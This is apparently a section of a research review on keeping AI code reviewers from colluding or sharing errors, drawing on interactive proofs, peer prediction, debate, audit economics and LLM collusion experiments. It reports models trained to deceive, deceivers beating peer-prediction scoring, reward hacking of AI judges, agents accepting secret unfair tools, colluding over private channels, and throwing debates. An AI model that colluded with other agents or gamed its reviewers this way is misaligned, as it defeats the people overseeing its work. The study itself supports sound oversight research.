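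With one prover, a verifier can check only the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, which researchers believe is a smaller class than it can check with two. A lone prover can adapt each answer to the questions it has already heard. Babai and colleagues' verifier can prevent this by putting all its questions to one prover and then repeating one of them, chosen at random, to the other. The second prover doesn't know the other questions, so it can't tailor its answer to them.

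The questions have to overlap for the verifier to check the answers against each other. If the verifier picked the clause and the variable independently in a formula with 10,000 variables, the variable would appear in the clause only 3 times in 10,000. Aaronson and colleagues proved that several provers who receive independent random questions are at most modestly more useful than one. The verifier can compensate by asking more questions. If it asks about 100 clauses and 100 variables, about three of the variables will appear in the clauses on average. In a review pipeline, giving each reviewer a different part of the code covers more code but doesn't let the operator check one reviewer against another.

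Timing can also pass information between separated agents. Babai and colleagues note that when a message arrives could carry information, so they fix the schedule of messages in advance. An operator could do the same by sending each agent its questions at set times, however long the other agent takes to reply.

### Consistent answers that are false

A formula is satisfiable exactly when a consistent set of answers exists, so checking the answers for consistency also checks whether the claim of satisfiability is true. This doesn't hold for most claims in a code review. Two reviewers can describe in detail how a payment service ignores duplicate refunds without contradicting each other, even if the service doesn't ignore them. If the reviewers are copies of one model and have read the same out-of-date document, they will pass any cross-examination honestly, because each is reporting what it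 believes.

Cross-examination is better suited to catching invented evidence. Suppose two reviewers say they ran the shop's standard test, which creates 40 orders and cancels some. The shop could ask one reviewer for the full history of a randomly chosen order and the other for one amount in that history. Reviewers that ran the test can look up the answers, while those that made up their results have to guess. The shop should avoid questions with an obvious answer, since copies of a model often give the same answer without communicating. The shop could also run the test itself, so questioning the reviewers only makes sense when it costs much less than repeating their work.

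Researchers have begun to adapt interactive proofs to AI. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) uses neural networks as the agents in such proofs. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies proofs with a single prover for calculations that consult an outside source, such as human judgment or the web. Earlier single-prover results don't carry over to these calculations. Its proofs work if the source has a special mathematical structure, or if the result would stay the same when a small fraction of the source's answers were wrong. The shop's case would fail the second condition if the verdict depended on one mistaken sentence about duplicate refunds.

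### Paying for agreement without knowing the answer

An operator can also try to reward honest work more than false agreement, but often doesn't know the right verdict. *Peer prediction* is a family of payment rules that compare agents' reports with one another instead of with the truth.

Paying two graders whenever they agree is a poor rule, because both can earn the maximum by passing everything unread. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, proposed subtracting the agreement that one would expect anyway:

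pay = agreement on the same item − agreement between verdicts on different items.

Two graders who always say "pass" agree on every item, but their verdicts on different items also always match, so they earn 1 − 1 = 0. Suppose instead that two graders each pass 80% of items and agree on 90%. If you compare one grader's verdict on one item with the other's verdict on another, both will be "pass" 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and both "fail" 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. They match 68% of the time in total, so the graders earn 0.90 − 0.68 = 0.22.

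| What both graders do | Agreement on the same item | Agreement on different items | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass everything | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Pass 80% of items at random | 68% | 68% | 0 |
| Examine the work, pass 80% and agree on 90% | 90% | 68% | 0.22 |
| Reject the longest 20% of items, unread | 100% | 68% | 0.32 |

In the last row, graders who judge by length earn more than the graders who did the work, which is a serious weakness in the rule. They agree perfectly, and the rule doesn't penalise their agreement as blind because their answers depend on the item.

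Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, proved that this problem is general. Anyone who glances at a student's essay can see its length, layout and grammatical mistakes, and graders can coordinate on such features at almost no cost. If a payment rule uses only the graders' reports, and its designer doesn't know in advance how informative reports are distributed, it cannot guarantee that honest work is the best-paid arrangement. Dasgupta and Ghosh had proved that honest effort pays best under their rule, but in their model a grader who makes no effort learns nothing about the item. (The rule also pays just as well if both graders report the opposite of what they think.)

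A shared mistake gets the same protection, even if nobody intends to cheat. Suppose 5% of the changes have a fault that appears only when a customer presses a button twice, and the two hard-working graders both miss it and pass those changes. If one grader learns to spot the fault and rejects those changes, its agreement with the other falls from 90% to 85%. It now passes 75% of changes, so the expected agreement falls to 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 65%. Becoming more accurate has therefore lowered its pay from 0.22 to 0.20.

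The obvious remedy is to check some of the verdicts against a trusted source. Dasgupta and Ghosh showed that in their model, even a tiny chance that a trusted grader also assesses each item makes honest effort essentially the only stable outcome. Gao and colleagues argue for dropping peer prediction once trusted checks are available. Their simpler rule pays graders for matching the trusted verdict on checked items and a fixed amount on the rest. They proved that this rule makes honest work the best-paid arrangement with fewer checks than the peer-prediction rules they examined need.

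The simpler rule ignores the other graders' reports and pays a fixed amount for unchecked items, so the trusted checks only have to make up for the effort of careful work. Under peer prediction, they also have to outweigh the bonus for grading by length, which in the table earns 0.10 more than honest work. Suppose careful work matches the trusted verdict 90% of the time and skimming 70%, and a match earns 100 points. Careful work then earns an average of 20 points more on each checked item. If the shop checks one item in twenty, that averages 1 point per item, which is enough if the reviewer values the effort saved by skimming at less than 1 point.

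### Peer prediction with language models

For an AI agent, "pay" is a number that developers use to train it, select it or adjust its answers. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, used such a number to adjust the verdicts of three small models that judged whether answers to exam questions were correct. For each pair of judges, they counted four outcomes and calculated

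(both say correct × both say incorrect) − (only the first says correct × only the second says correct).

If one judge always gives the same verdict, the result is zero. For the hard-working graders in the table, it is 0.75 × 0.15 − 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.11, exactly half their reward under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. Chen and colleagues multiplied the results from two batches of questions so that the expected reward could not be negative. They let each judge shift its verdicts toward higher rewards over ten rounds, without retraining the models.

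A majority of the adjusted judges was right on 87.0% of the questions in ARC-Challenge, a school science test, and 70.7% in MMLU, a broad knowledge test. The best alternative methods scored 78.0% and 60.0%. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the score rose from 18.1% to 22.5%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

Much of the improvement came from weaker judges catching up with the strongest. On ARC-Challenge, the judges began at 57.2%, 59.8% and 82.9%, and all three finished between 85.0% and 86.2%. This is useful if a team doesn't know which of its models is best, but it also means that the judges became more alike. The experiment did not include judges that were trying to deceive anyone.

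The theory behind the method assumes that the judges' reports are independent once the true answer is fixed. Chen and colleagues say this holds naturally because the judges run separately. But Kohli's nine judges also ran separately, and their errors still had a correlation of 0.39.

Reviewers usually write comments as well as verdicts, and two comments rarely match word for word. Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, therefore gave a model pairs of texts and asked whether both came from the same source. Some pairs really did, while others were shuffled. The score is

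share of real pairs it recognises − share of shuffled pairs it takes for real.

If the model labels 90% of the real pairs and 20% of the shuffled pairs as real, the score is 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70. For written responses, this is equivalent to comparing agreement on the same item with agreement across different items.

Robertson and Koyejo tested the method on ten sets of translations, summaries and peer reviews of scientific papers, using about 30 instructions for each set. Some instructions asked GPT-4o-mini to do the task faithfully, and others asked it to distort the content or make little effort. They then measured how often a pair of faithful texts scored higher than a pair with one faithful and one bad text, where guessing would give 50%. This happened 70% to 77% of the time for the translations and summaries but only 54% of the time for the peer reviews. The same model did worse on nine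 of the ten sets when asked to judge quality directly, even though it was given the source.

The peer reviews are the closest to a code-review pipeline, and their detailed scores are discouraging. Faithful reviews scored 0.901 on average, low-effort reviews 0.894, and reviews that misreported the paper's results 0.893. The human referees' reviews scored only 0.818. This may be because one model wrote all the machine reviews to the same template, so even the low-effort ones had a lot in common with the others.

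Robertson and Koyejo warn that their method "measures information shared with peers, not correctness". They did not test agents that deliberately fill their answers with details from the source. In the shop, a reviewer could quote many lines of the code change and approve it without checking anything.

### When the deceivers are a majority

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, tested peer prediction against models that try to mislead. A small model, which they call the expert, estimates how probable one agent's answer is, first unaided and then after reading another agent's answer. The second agent's score is

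log P(first agent's answer | second agent's answer) − log P(first agent's answer).

If reading the second answer triples the probability, the score is log 3, or about 1.1. If it halves the probability, the score is about −0.7. The expert needs to know only whether one answer helps to predict the other, not which answer is right.

Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-weight model to give deceptive answers, then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. The second round of training restored most of the accuracy the model had lost, although the expert was about 60 times smaller than the model. Training on the verdicts of a conventional AI judge worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion weights.

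Scores tracked correctness less well when the expert was larger. Their correlation with the correctness of individual answers was 0.19 for an expert with 0.5 billion weights and −0.16 for one with 7 billion. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a strong expert can work out much of the answer alone, while a weak one has to rely on the other agent's answer, so a misleading answer damages its prediction more and earns a lower score. The correlation between a topic's average score and its accuracy also varied widely by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

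The paper's theorems cover an agent that deceives alone, and the paper leaves collusion as an open problem. It does report a small test with four copies of one model, some of them instructed to deceive. With a 7-billion-weight expert, a single deceiver scored lower than the honest copies, but two or three deceivers scored higher. With a much smaller expert, the honest copies still scored higher when there were two deceivers, and the results for three were mixed.

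These deceivers had the same instructions but no shared plan. Reviewers that had agreed on one detailed false story would make each other's answers even easier to predict, so the test may well understate the danger. The result also gives the shop little reason to expect protection against honest mistakes, because if all three reviewers miss the double refund, the majority is wrong.

### Two opponents and a judge

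In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a debate in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides which wins. Unlike in the joint revision described earlier, the debaters don't try to agree, and only the judge's decision counts. Each debater can read everything the other says, and the judge relies on their having opposing goals. The verifier in a two-prover proof relies instead on keeping the provers apart, since they may have the same goal.

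The shop could have one agent argue for approving a change and another for rejecting it, before a judge that hasn't read the code. The judge would probably never find the double refund by itself. But if the agent arguing for rejection suggests pressing the button twice, the judge can run that one test. That agent also has a reason to look for such a fault, whereas a grader rewarded for agreeing has none.

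*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes the first debate experiments, in which debaters helped a limited judge classify images by revealing information about them. Later researchers used questions about a passage that the debaters could read but the judge could not. They compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI system argues for an answer that may be wrong. Debate helped judges more, probably because an opponent could point to evidence that a lone adviser would leave out. The advantage was smaller in mathematics, coding and logic.

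According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges answer such questions. Making the debaters more persuasive improved the results further, although it might have misled the judges instead. But the 2026 paper found that debate helped human judges correct themselves and did not help weaker AI models do so. This seems to conflict with the title of *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. That study used tasks with answers that researchers could verify, and a judge may find arguments about such tasks easier to follow. The shop would almost certainly use an AI judge, so the conflict is a reason to test the judge on known faults before relying on it.

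Training creates a further problem, because debaters can learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studied this in a model trained on an AI judge's verdicts. (Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task properly, and RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback.) The paper compared three formats: an answer alone, an answer with an opponent's reply, and an answer with a reply and a rebuttal. With a deliberately weakened judge, each extra turn helped keep the verdicts closer to the truth and made the trained model more accurate. A weak judge with a rebuttal did nearly as well as a normal judge without one. However, the researchers noted that the opponent easily swayed the judge.

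If a judge makes the same mistake every time, a dishonest debater can win by steering the argument toward it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* cites theoretical work on this danger and suggests using several different judges. This should help to the extent that the judges' mistakes differ, but the evidence on panels suggests that a second AI judge will often make the same mistakes as the first.

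Debaters can also share a false belief. *How to Avoid Debate* objects that debate assumes two equally able systems, one of which is truthful. If both debaters believe that the payment service ignores duplicate refunds, neither is likely to make the decisive argument. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that AI debaters are more persuasive when they believe what they are arguing. If one of two copies of a model is assigned to argue against a mistake they share, it may therefore be less convincing, and the debate would tend to favour the mistake.

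### Rewards that agents may not care about

Opposed rewards remove one motive for collusion. Suppose the winner of a debate gets 1 point and the loser gets −1. The total is always zero, so no secret agreement can make both debaters better off in points. Two copies of an agent debating each other therefore lack the reason to cooperate that they have in the prisoner's dilemma.

This argument assumes that the debaters care only about the points. Suppose each also values getting the faulty change through at 3 points. The agent arguing for rejection gets 1 point if it wins and the shop rejects the change. If it loses on purpose, it gets −1 + 3 = 2 points, and the other debater gets 1 + 3 = 4. Both now prefer a fake debate, even though the official rewards are exactly opposed. The shop could discourage this by making a win worth more to each debater than the change, but it would have to know how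 much they want the change.

Training on opposed rewards may produce agents that try to win, but they may also have other goals. Some agents in the July incident gave up their own chance of passing to help the others, and an agent that would do that might also lose an argument on purpose.

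## What have audits shown about keeping inspector and inspected apart?

Debaters with opposed rewards can still fake a debate if both want the same result. A similar problem arises when a company hires its own auditor. The auditor is supposed to report faults that the company would rather hide, but also wants to be hired again next year, so a clean report suits them both. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

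### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered plants with a high potential for pollution to submit an audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and sent the readings to the plant and the regulator.

The rules barred firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row and let the regulator strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

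The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat and ran through 2009 and 2010. The researchers changed the arrangement for about half of the plants, chosen at random. They randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor, which the plant could not replace, and a central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees. Engineering colleges that never audited plants of this type remeasured a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on their accuracy. The half whose readings came closest to the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

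Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of plants under the old arrangement, whose auditors did not expect the recheck. The table shows how many readings of airborne particles were between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

| | Old arrangement | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' readings | 19% | 14% |

Auditors under the old arrangement reported 93% of plants as within the limit for these particles, but the colleges found 59% of the plants above it. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the old readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new arrangement cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

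In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and the same firms reported more pollution where the new rules applied. The reform therefore did not work merely by attracting more honest firms.

Plants under the new arrangement also polluted less than those under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the worst polluters, so the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% where the excess was less than half the limit. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because a few extremely dirty plants under the old arrangement contribute a lot to it. Capping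 the top 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11.

### Which ties did the reform cut?

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. When the accuracy bonus began, reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations at the plants with the new arrangement, relative to the others, which suggests that the bonus mattered. But this is a comparison over time, and something else could have changed at the same moment.

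The researchers argue that raising auditors' fees, checking their work and assigning them to plants each depended on the other two. If a regulator raises the fee but never checks the work, auditors can keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the plant. If it checks the work but lets plants choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still brings in clients. If it assigns auditors at the old fee, they can't afford to measure anything.

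These changes did much more to limit the plant's power to choose and pay its auditor than to limit the information that passed between them. Auditors still spent whole days at the plant, arranged the dates in advance and knew whom they were inspecting. They could also talk to the manager, who could offer them a bribe.

The most important fact hidden from the auditors was which readings the colleges would recheck. If an auditor invents the results of ten visits and each has an independent 20% chance of a recheck, the auditor avoids every recheck with probability 0.8^10, or about 11%. An auditor who knew the selection in advance could have measured honestly on those visits and invented the rest.

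A recheck can also catch an honest mistake, which peer prediction may reward if the other graders make it too. But the colleges used the same equipment and procedures as the auditors, so a fault in the method would have affected both readings. The problem would be worse if the online shop rechecked its reviewers with another copy of the same model. Pressing the refund button twice in a test would be a better recheck. Duflo and colleagues add that their results cover only two years, and that the colleges might eventually have colluded with the auditors.

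### Why a fixed wage does not buy honesty

An economic theory helps explain why a neutral paymaster is not enough. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Tirole (1985) considered organisations with three levels: an owner, a supervisor and a worker. In his main example, the worker makes parts, and the supervisor inspects a sample and tells the owner how many are faulty. The owner sees only that the parts have arrived.

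If the owner could see every payment between the supervisor and the worker, the owner could get honest reports cheaply. The supervisor would have no reason to lie, because the wage would be the same whatever the findings. Paying the worker less after a bad report would give the worker a reason to be careful.

Now suppose a bad report costs the worker 100, and the worker can secretly pay the supervisor 20 for a good one. The worker gains 80 and the supervisor gains 20, so the supervisor always gives a good report. Tirole showed that in this example the owner learns nothing, however much he pays, and might as well not employ a supervisor.

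The owner can do better if he later sees something that depends on the quality of the parts, such as customers' complaints, and ties the supervisor's pay to it. The rechecks in Gujarat served this purpose. An operator of AI reviewers could use faults found after release, although this evidence arrives late and leaves out faults that nobody has found.

Tirole thought colluders would mostly reward each other with favours rather than money. Long relationships make it easier to return a favour, and he suggested this is one reason organisations hire outside consultants and move civil servants between posts. Fresh-session review goes further by giving the reviewer no memory of earlier sessions, but the reviewer may still cooperate with a copy of itself, as some models did in the prisoner's dilemma.

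### Bribing an inspector whose incentives are secret

Paying inspectors enough to refuse every bribe can be expensive. In *Making Corruption Harder*, Ortner and Chassang (2017) asked whether an employer could save money by keeping each inspector's incentives secret from the party being inspected.

In a simple example, a factory saves 40 by dumping waste and loses 100 if the inspector reports it. The inspector receives a bonus of B but loses it if the employer discovers a false report, which happens one time in four. The inspector's expected loss from lying is therefore B/4, and he or she will accept any bribe larger than that.

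If the factory knows the bonus, the employer has to set it at 160. The inspector then wants a bribe of more than 160/4 = 40 to lie, which would use up everything the factory would save.

Suppose instead that the employer gives 40% of inspectors a bonus of 160 and the rest no bonus at all, and the factory can't tell which kind it is facing. The average bonus is only 64. The factory pays a bribe only if the inspector accepts it, so its options are:

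| Bribe offered | Inspectors who accept | Expected gain from dumping |
|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing | 60% | 40 − 0.4 × 100 = 0 |
| 20 | 60% | 40 − 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 100 = −12 |
| Just over 40 | All | 40 − 40 = 0 |

(The two zeros are really slightly below zero, because the factory also pays a little for the bribe itself.)

Dumping is unprofitable for the factory, even though more than half of the inspectors would file a false report for a tiny bribe. The factory can offer a small bribe and risk meeting an inspector who refuses, or offer a large one and overpay most of the time. The employer saves 60% compared with the known bonus, and could bring the average bonus down to about 37 by spreading the bonuses over many levels.

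Ortner and Chassang also found that secretly varying inspectors' bonuses can backfire. Inspectors already differ in private ways, such as how much they dislike lying. If few of them are cheap to bribe but many are only moderately expensive, removing the bonus from some makes more inspectors willing to lie than raising it for others deters. In that case, paying everyone the same bonus works better. The right choice depends on facts about the inspectors that an employer rarely knows.

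The scheme also fails if inspectors can prove what they earn. An inspector without a bonus could show the factory a payslip and settle for a tiny bribe. Proof might be harder for AI reviewers than for people, because an agent that receives a copy of a reviewer's instructions can't easily tell whether they are real. But if an operator gives every reviewer the same instructions, a writer that once worked as a reviewer and kept notes would already know them.

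The argument holds equally if the employer varies how closely it checks inspectors instead of what it pays them. The shop could recheck nearly all verdicts from some reviewers and few from others, without telling the writer which reviewers are which. Whether this would deter a language model is unknown, since an agent may not connect its score to its actions.

### A private channel between teammates

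Nakamura and colleagues ran the opposite experiment with AI agents, adding a private channel between two agents in three cooperative tasks. In the first, agents with different skills divide up software jobs, and the team scores well if it finishes many important jobs without two agents picking the same one. In the second, hospital departments schedule patients while a separate agent moves supplies between departments. In the third, agents look for meeting times that suit as many people as possible.

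All the agents could write on a public channel, and the researchers gave two of them, chosen at random, a private channel as well. To measure its effect on actions, they calculated how far each agent's reward fell short of the most it could have earned by changing only its own choice. If the pair fell short by 1 point on average and the other agents by 4, the pair had a *coalition advantage* of 3. To measure the effect on messages, they had GPT-5.4 rate the conversations for collusion from 0 to 5.

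The nineteen models showed some signs of collusion, but only the private channel's effect on what the agents wrote was statistically reliable. On average, the channel raised the message score by 0.51 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.35 to 0.71. It also raised the coalition advantage, a measure of what the agents gained, by 0.31, but the interval of −0.52 to 1.19 is consistent with no effect. Eleven of the nineteen models showed some increase in advantage, about what one would expect by chance.

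Even the messages may be fairly innocent. In one of the researchers' examples of collusion without instructions, an agent tells its partner that it is taking a poster job and suggests that they avoid duplicates and "cover more ground", which good teammates would also say in public. The experiment also can't separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having a second place to talk.

In a follow-up with GPT-4.1 mini, the private channel did raise the coalition advantage in actions, by 2.18 over 50 matched pairs of runs (interval 0.07 to 4.30). The researchers treat this result as exploratory because they chose the model for the large effect it had shown in the first experiment.

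Agents colluded more clearly when the researchers told the pair to maximise its joint reward. The message score rose by at least one point in 15 of the 19 models with this instruction, and in 2 without it. Yet models with higher message scores did not tend to gain a larger advantage. An operator who only reads messages could therefore punish agents that discuss a deal but never carry it out, and miss agents that gain an advantage without writing anything suspicious.

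The model that read the conversations seems reasonably competent. Three people rated 36 of the conversations, and the model's ratings matched their shared opinion about as well as a single person's did. But even the people often disagreed about whether agents were trying to manipulate others.

Reading the private channel did help when the agents had been told to collude. A monitor, another run of the same model, looked for private deals and reported them on the public channel. Over 40 matched pairs of runs, this cut the average coalition advantage from 3.80 to 0.42. The monitor's task was easy because the agents discussed their plans openly in a channel the researchers had built. In the July incident, OpenAI did not intend the agents to have a channel at all.

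Which agents colluded also mattered. In the hospital task, pairs that included the agent in charge of supplies achieved their aims more reliably than pairs of ordinary departments, which had fewer useful actions available. The combiner in the shop's pipeline is in a similar position, since a dishonest combiner can ignore all three reviewers' votes, while a dishonest reviewer controls only one.

### Offering agents a secret advantage

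*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) tested whether agents offered a private channel would accept it when they were free to refuse. The agents played two four-player games. In *Liar's Bar*, players lay cards face down and say what they are, and the next player may challenge the claim. In *Cleanup*, players compete for apples but must also keep a shared river clean, or no more apples grow.

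A player received an offer of either a private message channel or secret strategic hints. The offer described the tool as secret and unfair to the other players. If the player accepted, it chose a partner, and the tool became active only if the partner also agreed.

Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused. But when Zeng and Rudzicz described the tools neutrally, without mentioning unfairness, Qwen accepted the channel in 58% of offers and the hints in 90%. Claude accepted the channel every time and the hints 49% of the time. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, showed the same pattern.

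These models evidently responded more to the description than to what the tool could do. That is not necessarily a failing, since a private channel can have honest uses and a neutral description gives less reason for suspicion. Claude's refusals are also hard to interpret because it refused even tools that the offer described as fair and open to everyone. An operator who sees a model refuse an obviously unfair deal learns little about how it will use a channel with an ordinary name such as "notes".

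Both games also reward selfish play, and bluffing is part of the rules in *Liar's Bar*. When the researchers removed the instruction to maximise survival and points, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints fell from 100% to 14%, but it still accepted the channel every time. The eight models with publicly available weights did not change their answers. A model that cheats at cards might still review code honestly, so these acceptance rates are not estimates of how often reviewers would collude.

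*Liar's Bar* resembles a review pipeline in one respect, because a challenge is a kind of inspection. Partners can protect each other by never challenging each other's claims. The secret hints told them to do this and to challenge the other players instead. In games between four small models, partners with a working tool coordinated against the other players and took a lasting lead in points. Because the hints spelled out the strategy, the result shows that the models would follow a collusive plan, but not that they would have come up with it themselves.

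### Choosing a reviewer and drawing one by lot

When GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 accepted the hints in these games, they chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as their partner 97% and 95% of the time, respectively. Claude refused every invitation, so these alliances almost never formed. Each player had three possible partners, and the two besides Claude nearly always agreed. If the researchers had assigned partners at random, about two-thirds of the alliances would have formed.

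So taking away an agent's choice doesn't always make collusion less likely. Removing that choice helps when agents know, or can learn, who will go along with them. The plants in Gujarat knew which auditors were lenient. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek apparently did not know that Claude would refuse, but agents with a record of earlier answers could find out quickly.

Random assignment offers the most protection when unreliable reviewers are rare. Suppose the shop has 30 reviewers and 3 of them would approve anything for a particular writer. If the writer picks its own panel of three, it can pick exactly those. If the shop draws the panel by lot, the chance that at least two of the three are on it, enough to approve the change, is

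(3 × 27 + 1) / 4,060 ≈ 2%,

where 4,060 is the number of possible panels. But if all 30 reviewers are copies of one model and any of them would agree to the deal, the draw makes no difference. Random assignment breaks up arrangements between particular agents, not a willingness that they all share.

The writer must also be unable to get a new panel by withdrawing a change and resubmitting it. If each panel has a 2% chance of being favourable, a writer that makes 50 attempts has about a 64% chance of meeting at least one favourable panel (1 − 0.98^50). The plants in Gujarat could not dismiss their auditors. Similarly, the shop could send a resubmitted change back to the same panel, or at least show the combiner every earlier rejection.

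Drawing reviewers by lot also makes favouritism easier to measure. Suppose a reviewer missed 30% of the faults in one writer's changes and 10% of those in everyone else's. If writers choose their reviewers, the difference might only mean that this writer sends that reviewer its hardest work. With random assignment and enough cases, that explanation becomes unlikely. Like the coalition advantage, this comparison measures what a pair of agents achieved rather than what they wrote.

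A count of rejections is less informative. Ortner and Chassang point out that reports of crime depend both on how much crime there is and on how often inspectors report it, so a fall in reports may mean less crime or more bribery. Similarly, if the shop's reviewers reject fewer changes, the writer may have improved or the reviewers may have become lenient. Somebody has to recheck a sample of the approved changes to find out which.

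### Money, choice, messages and identity

The arrangements in these studies leave quite different ties in place:

| Arrangement | Who picks the inspector or partner | Who sets the rewards | Can the two make a private deal? | What is hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old audits | The plant | The plant | Yes | Nothing from each other |
| Gujarat, new audits | A random draw | A central fund | Yes, but the auditor risks more | Which readings the colleges will recheck |
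| Secret bonuses | The employer | The employer | Yes, but they may not agree on a price | How much the inspector would lose |
| Private channel in team tasks | The researchers, at random | The task's scoring rule | Yes | The pair's messages, from the other agents |
| Secret tools in games | The player | The game's scoring rule | Only if both accept the tool | The alliance, from the other players |

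None of these arrangements hid the two parties' identities from each other, so they provide no direct evidence about blind review. In principle, hiding names supports random assignment, because a reviewer that doesn't know whose work it has received can't easily keep a promise to a particular writer. But the writer could still identify itself by putting an agreed phrase in a comment.

The Gujarat reform provides the strongest evidence in the table because it involved real auditors and real money, and its results were measured independently. It suggests that an operator can make inspectors report much more honestly without stopping them from talking to those they inspect, if it controls who inspects whom, what inspectors gain from a favourable report and how often somebody else checks their work. The comparison with AI agents is weakest on incentives. Gujarat's auditors wanted fees, and the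 reform changed how they could earn them. An operator can choose an AI reviewer at random and recheck its work in much the same way, but it may not know which incentives would influence the reviewer.

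## What does isolation cost, and how can hidden information be restored?

An operator who hides a fact to protect a reviewer's judgment may hide one the reviewer needs. The result is often only a pointless objection or some repeated work. The harm is most serious when no reviewer has enough information to see a fault, because they can all reason well and still approve the faulty work.

### A fault between two components

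Suppose the refund feature has grown so large that the shop gives each of its three reviewers a different component to read. All three know that the change passes its tests and does what the request asks. Reviewer A reads the code for the button, which sends the refund request again if it gets no reply within ten seconds. Reviewer B reads the refund component, which can take fifteen seconds to reply on a busy day. The component pays every request it receives, because a customer may return several items. Reviewer C reads the code for the confirmation email.

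Each component looks sensible by itself, but on a busy day a customer who presses the button once will get two refunds. The reviewers didn't collude, copy each other or read carelessly, so the remedies for those failures don't help. A different model in reviewer A's place would approve the same code, and nine reviewers who each read one component would all approve, just as three did.

Psychologists call a task like this a *hidden profile*. In the version that Stasser and Titus introduced in 1985, the facts that all group members share favour the wrong option, and each member also has facts that nobody else has. Only the combined facts show which option is right, and the members don't know what the others lack. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, which found that groups talked much more about facts everyone already had than about facts only one member had.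 Even after discussion, these groups found the right answer less often than groups whose members all had every fact.

### Language models with split information

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, gave groups of language models 65 hidden-profile tasks. In one task, four agents choose where people should take shelter. All four know that West City, across a bridge, has hotels with supplies, and that East Town, through a tunnel, has volunteers. North Hill has only a school that offers no privacy, and a mudslide blocks its walking trails.

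One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a fire is blocking the truck. The group has to combine these facts in pairs to rule out both towns and choose North Hill, which people can still reach by the driveway.

The researchers tried three such tasks on people and on GPT-4.1. The table shows how often they chose correctly.

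| | Split facts, before discussion | Split facts, after discussion | All the facts from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

Across all 65 tasks and 15 models, groups with the facts split among their members were right 30.1% of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts were right 80.7% of the time. GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the tasks, which the researchers selected because it usually solved them with all the facts and usually failed without them. The results therefore don't show how often real decisions depend on information split in this way.

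When Li and colleagues made every agent disclose everything in its first message, GPT-4.1's accuracy on 18 of the tasks rose from 3.7% to 92.6%, so the agents could use the facts once they had them. Telling the agents to share everything worked much less well, reaching 46.7% accuracy in a separate test on three tasks. Discussion also helped larger groups less, raising accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven. However, the larger groups had different tasks, and only five for each size.

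Full disclosure is easy when each agent has about eight facts. A software component contains thousands, so full disclosure in the shop would mean giving every reviewer all the code. A shorter procedure achieved most of the same gain, raising GPT-4.1's accuracy on the 18 tasks to 80.0%. For two rounds, each agent stated one or two relevant facts and one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each then summarised the strongest evidence and the remaining doubts before voting.

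The shop could similarly ask each reviewer to list what its component needs from the others and what it does when they are slow or fail. A fresh reviewer that read "resends after ten seconds" beside "pays every request, may take fifteen seconds" would have a good chance of noticing the fault without seeing anyone's verdict.

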